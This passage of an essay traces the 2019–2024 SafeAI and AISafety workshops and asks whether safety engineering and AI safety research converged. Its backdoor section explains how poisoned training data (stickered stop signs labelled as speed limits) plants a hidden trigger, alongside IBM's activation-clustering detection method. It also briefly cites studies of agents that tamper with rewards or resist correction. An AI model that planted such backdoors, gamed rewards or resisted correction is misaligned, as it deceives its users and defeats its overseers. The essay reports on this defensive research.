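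In *Managing Uncertainty of AI-based Perception for Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Schwaiger and Weiß (2019) took the position that AI-based perception was not yet reliable enough for autonomous cars beyond prototypes. They surveyed ways to measure a network's uncertainty about what it perceives, and proposed passing that information to a system that manages safety while the vehicle is moving.

Bayesian neural networks, one such method, use a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. The software can run the same image through the network several times, drawing different weights from these ranges each time. If every run gives a 95% probability of a pedestrian, the uncertainty is fairly low. If the results vary between 20% and 90%, it is high, and the car can slow down or rely more on another sensor. This provides an uncertainty estimate for each detection while the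 car is driving, which the average miss rate from a test before deployment can't do.

The uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high when the network is wrong. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues' *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* starts from the problem that accurate networks often fail to indicate when their predictions may be wrong. The cyclist at night is a hard case because a network trained on few such images may miss the cyclist and predict a clear road with high confidence. Fraunhofer IKS's *Determining uncertainty, part 1* describes work on methods that assign higher uncertainty to cases unlike the training data.

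### Explanations with invented facts

The paper with the title closest to Lécué's own subject was a poster, *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*. Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019) looked at hospital records, in which most test results are missing for most patients because no doctor ordered the tests. Developers usually fill the gaps with estimates, a practice called imputation, because models trained on the fuller data tend to predict better.

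In their example, a model predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital, and an explanation method lists five factors behind the prediction. The third most important is an albumin level of 2.4 and the fifth is a systolic blood pressure of 90, but both values were estimated, not measured. The explanation may describe the model correctly, since the model did use those numbers, but still be false about the patient.

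A doctor who noticed the missing test might stop trusting the system, but it would be more dangerous if the doctor didn't notice. Doctors measure troponin, a muscle protein, when they suspect a heart attack. If the explanation gave low troponin as a reason for low risk, a doctor might assume that someone had already ruled out a heart attack. The estimate would also be poor, because it would come from patients whose doctors had reason to order the test.

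Ahmad and colleagues suggested recording only whether a test result exists. This is informative because doctors usually have a reason for ordering a test, and an explanation that uses it refers to something that happened. The researchers compared the options by predicting length of stay from the records of 76,000 patients. The average error was 2.08 days with an elaborate form of imputation, 2.40 days with average values in the gaps, 2.46 days with simple indicators of whether a result existed, and 4.09 days with only the variables that had no gaps. Keeping the explanations honest therefore added about nine hours to the best model's average error, which seems a small loss of accuracy in this case.

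These figures measure prediction rather than the quality of explanations, and the troponin case is hypothetical. A later paper, *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), supports the technical half of the argument. It compared several imputation methods and found that the choice of method can change Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The factors that appear to matter can therefore depend on how someone filled in the missing data. Neither paper shows how often this misleads doctors.

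### What counted as a problem, and as proof

In the research on side effects, a system can be unsafe even when nothing has malfunctioned. Turner and colleagues studied the best possible behaviour under a given reward, and Lindner and colleagues defined side effects as those that would remain even if the system behaved that way. Henne and colleagues took the car's objective as given and thought a better detector would help. Ahmad and colleagues were closer to the engineers, but they feared the harm caused when a person acts on a misleading output.

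Their evidence differed accordingly. Grid worlds are useful for showing that an idea can fail. One agent that puts the vase back on the belt is enough to show that a penalty can backfire, and the same reasoning applies to larger systems that use that penalty. Success in five grid worlds is much weaker evidence that an idea works, because it might fail in a sixth. The engineers wanted evidence about one system in its intended setting. Enough of this evidence can convince an assessor to approve the system, but it applies poorly to a different machine or road.

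The two approaches overlap most on what a machine should do when it should not continue. An impact penalty compares actions with a safe default, and doing nothing is not a safe default for a moving car. Lindner and colleagues suggested that experts could design a safe default for each task, but warned that this takes time and is not always possible. Safety engineers already do similar work when they decide how a vehicle should stop after a fault.

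## Did the workshops bring safety engineering and AI safety together?

Safety engineers and AI safety researchers shared a programme at these workshops, but there is little sign that they went on to work together. The organizers' most direct attempt to join the two fields was the AI Safety Landscape, a project to agree on a map of AI safety knowledge. It took up the second day in Macao and held another meeting in New York, but it seems never to have produced one.

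### The AI Safety Landscape

In *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides from 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described AI safety as a legitimate domain that was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering. They thought people needed to agree on terms before they could compare methods and see the gaps. They hoped their landscape would develop into a body of knowledge, a reference work on what practitioners should know.

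They wanted to coordinate with three existing efforts: a research landscape by the Future of Life Institute, a body of knowledge by York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), and DeepMind's division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Terms mattered because people could use the same word differently. In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward explained that DeepMind used "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system in operation. Safety engineers use it to mean the case that a system is safe enough to put into operation.

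According to the AISafety call, invited speakers in Macao were to give a short pitch on each "dimension" of the map and then join panels. The organizers wanted only a preliminary agreement on the field's scope and main categories.

The New York meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI. Participants discussed an interactive online guide with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and others, such as journalists. They had not decided whether it should be a wiki.

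They also discussed whether to include AGI. One reason to include it was that some AGI problems, such as value alignment, have counterparts in existing systems. But AGI was hypothetical, and some of its problems would not arise until systems became more powerful, so including them might be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term. Espinoza and colleagues recorded no decision. The argument for leaving AGI out has since weakened. Participants at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 updated an agreed list of research priorities, partly because autonomous agents were becoming more capable and more widely deployed, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

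Participants also asked whether ethics should have its own category, and they noted that the draft categories left out policy and governance. This was a serious gap, because the organizers had named regulators among the map's users. One proposal was to split the category "Foundations" into theory and context and risk assessment, with the last two kept together. Some of the notes also include the suggestion that risk assessment needed a different approach from the usual one in safety engineering, perhaps one based on studying how machines behave.

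People from more than a dozen organizations offered to help. The organizers expected the main contributors to be AAIP, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable and explainable machine learning. All three are closer to engineering than to research on AGI.

The organizers planned to release a specification document within a couple of months, covering the project's governance, the form of the map and revised categories. No specification or body of knowledge seems to have been published. At SafeAI in February 2021, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, invited people to join the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, apparently the same project under a new name. A directory entry from that October, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021),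 lists the consortium as active and describes its aim as a consensus-based online knowledge base. The only known paper under the project's original name, Hernández-Orallo's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), is a two-page paper in the proceedings of a conference on dependable systems.

The pandemic may be part of the reason, because the plan relied on face-to-face meetings at the two workshops and the next editions of both took place online. A map is still needed. MIT's AI risk project, which has no known link to the Landscape, now offers open datasets and common taxonomies because research on AI risks is scattered across papers, reports and overlapping frameworks.

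### Who submitted and who reviewed

The table gives the known figures for five editions. The SafeAI 2019 figures come from the programme CSER published, and the totals for both 2019 workshops include one invited paper.

| Workshop | Submissions | Full papers accepted | Full-paper acceptance rate | All papers, posters and talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | unknown | 12 | unknown | 22 |
| AISafety 2019 | unknown | 13 | unknown | 21 |
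| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 | 29.5% | 25 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 | 35% | 28 |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 | 72% | 8 |

SafeAI had slightly more submissions in 2023 than in 2021, so it did not stop for lack of papers. AISafety must have received about 20 submissions or more in 2019 to fill its programme, but it received only 11 in 2024.

The program committee was the most mixed part of SafeAI 2021. Espinoza and colleagues listed 55 members, including themselves. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who both study systems with the wrong objective, served alongside people from Renault, the Airbus subsidiary Apsys and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each paper had at least two reviewers, but it is not known whether a paper's reviewers usually came from different fields.

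The sessions were less mixed. One covered unfamiliar inputs, crash prediction and whether a detector's confidence can be trusted. Another covered attacks on face recognition, unreliable generated images and deepfakes. The papers on impact regularizers and self-modifying agents were in a session on autonomous agents. Each session had its own debate panel, so authors mostly debated people working on similar problems.

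The session on assurance came closest to mixing the two fields. In it, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks of the defence laboratory examined measures of how thoroughly a test exercises a neural network, and Gavin Leech, Nandi Schoots and Joar Skalse discussed the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit rules from examples. Skalse later co-wrote a paper on guarantees for AI systems that might threaten human survival.

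Authors who came back to SafeAI tended to stay with their own subjects. In 2019, Saasha Nair and colleagues presented a network for predicting car crashes, and in 2021 they presented an evaluation of such networks. Sandhya Saisubramanian presented a paper on side effects in 2019 and gave an invited talk on the same subject in 2021.

Both groups were still present at SafeAI 2023. Pedroza and colleagues listed a panel on AGI and alignment with Russell, another on the French industrial programme Confiance.ai, and a talk on driverless trains by Martin Rothfelder of Siemens. AISafety 2024 focused much more on engineering. None of its eight papers dealt with AGI, alignment or side effects, judging by the titles Pedroza and colleagues listed, and the two keynotes were about aviation certification and Confiance.ai. The organizers had announced a special focus on reinforcement learning, but no paper's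 title mentions it. Eight papers are too few to prove a trend, but Russell and Krakovna were also no longer on the program committee.

### Two papers with a wider use

"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering", by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research, was the best paper at SafeAI 2019, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. For example, an attacker could add images of stop signs with yellow stickers, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on it.

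The defence works because the network now applies the label "speed limit" in response to two different things, the features of a speed limit sign in the genuine images and a stop sign with a sticker in the poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues took the training images with a given label, recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer for each image, and used an algorithm to sort these records into two groups. The groups tend to be similar in size if the data are clean, but if an attacker has poisoned a small share of the images, those images tend to form a small, distinct group. Developers can inspect that group, correct the labels and retrain the network.

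This method is useful to both fields. For safety engineers, training images take the place of a specification, so a backdoor is in effect a false requirement that someone has secretly added. AI safety researchers had already included "training corruption" in their list of topics. IBM added the method to its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Three papers at SafeAI 2023 also dealt with backdoors and poisoned data. In one, researchers looked for signs of an attack in the network's weights instead of its activity. It is unclear how much the earlier paper influenced these three.

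*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, was a more deliberate attempt to connect the fields. It was a candidate for the same prize, and two of its four authors were SafeAI organizers. The paper collects features of AI systems that might affect safety, such as whether an operator can intervene and whether the system affects a safety-critical setting. It draws on cybernetics and machine learning as well as safety engineering.

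The same four authors, including Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, returned to a similar problem with Jess Whittlestone in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They observed that researchers often study a safety issue in one kind of AI, such as interruptibility in reinforcement learning. An engineer with a different kind of system then can't easily tell whether the issue applies. The paper mapped AI techniques to safety issues, so at least part of the Landscape's programme was published, under other names and on a smaller scale.

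### Is AI safety a kind of engineering?

The organizers saw AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued against a stronger view, the "Engineering Conception", that work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They preferred a definition that covers any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

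Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued that the Engineering Conception is either empty or too narrow. If it means only that both fields try to prevent harm, the reference to engineering adds nothing. If it requires engineering methods, it excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on alignment, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. They thought a good definition should explain why such work belongs with technical research such as anomaly detection.

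Their other argument is practical. If a research community gives priority to whatever promises to reduce harm most, considering only engineering projects leaves it with fewer options, so it can't make a better choice and may make a worse one. It might also fail to consult experts on harms that have no precedent in engineering, such as those from autonomous AI agents.

This argument depends on the first community being able to tell which projects are promising. If it often guesses wrong, a preference for engineering methods could help by screening out ideas that nobody can test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assumed their preferred community would judge projects on their merits, which is the difficult part, though they acknowledged that technical work is much easier to assess when the system already exists.

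The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the organizers, because they never required engineering methods. SafeAI 2019 had an invited talk by Peter Eckersley on impossibility theorems in value alignment, and SafeAI 2021 accepted a theoretical-sounding paper on self-modifying agents. The criticism applies better to the Landscape. Its draft categories left out policy and governance, as one would expect if engineers had set the boundaries, although participants noticed the gap themselves.

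Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, came closer to the organizers' view. They were concerned that people had come to associate AI safety mainly with existential risk, so they reviewed the literature to see what researchers worked on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage of a system's life. They found 2,666 papers by 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383.

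Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrong labels, followed by a lack of monitoring and by misspecified systems. The least common was "undesirable behaviour". This type included agents that tamper with their rewards or resist correction, as well as direct discussions of existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on technological safety. For instance, robustness to noise resembles the reliability that engineers demand in aviation and nuclear power.

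The search method favours this conclusion. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, but the review mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much work on advanced AI appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged this limit. They also excluded papers that dealt with a single narrow application, which probably removed a good deal of ordinary safety engineering, since engineers usually assess a particular machine for a particular use. The review is therefore most informative about the machine learning research that lies between the two fields.

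It also compares the subjects people study, and two groups can have similar concerns without reading each other's work. In November 2018, a contributor to the thread *AI and safety* on the system safety mailing list doubted whether the term "AI safety" had anything to do with "safety as we conceive it". A year after the Macao workshop, Ward still described two separate research communities, but thought each could learn from the other. Aryeh Englander, who had spoken on the subject at Johns Hopkins, later wrote that he kept meeting people who did not know about closely related work in safety engineering. These are individual impressions, but they come from both sides and are consistent with the divided sessions at SafeAI.

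### Other places to meet

Other workshops also tried to bring the two fields together. WAISE, held alongside the computer safety conference SAFECOMP, approached this from the engineering side. Its 2019 topics included side effects and reward hacking as well as certification, so engineers could hear about reward hacking without going to an AI conference. Both Espinoza and Russell were on its steering committee. In May 2019, researchers also met at a machine learning conference for a workshop on safe machine learning. Its co-organizer Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together the communities working on near-term and long-term safety. The organizers arranged it around DeepMind's three categories, so they had a common structure from the start, while those working on the Landscape were still trying to agree on one nine months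 later.

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, noted that AI safety had no independent conference, only regular workshops and panels at larger ones. Research on fairness in machine learning had also started with a workshop, but had its own conference by 2017. Neither SafeAI nor AISafety grew into a conference.

AI safety has more venues now. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its second conference in February 2026. Alignment researchers also have AAAI's special track. IJCAI's new workshop on safe physical AI seems closer to the engineers' concerns. Both groups may have better places to publish than in 2019, but less reason to attend the same session.

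Attempts to bring the fields together have continued. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur organized a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, so Alur also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), says that different communities were "just beginning" to address the problem from their own perspectives. Participants found no single concise definition of safety and agreed that its meaning depends on the context. For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. They proposed shared benchmarks and competitions to help researchers exchange ideas, a more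 limited goal than mapping the whole field.
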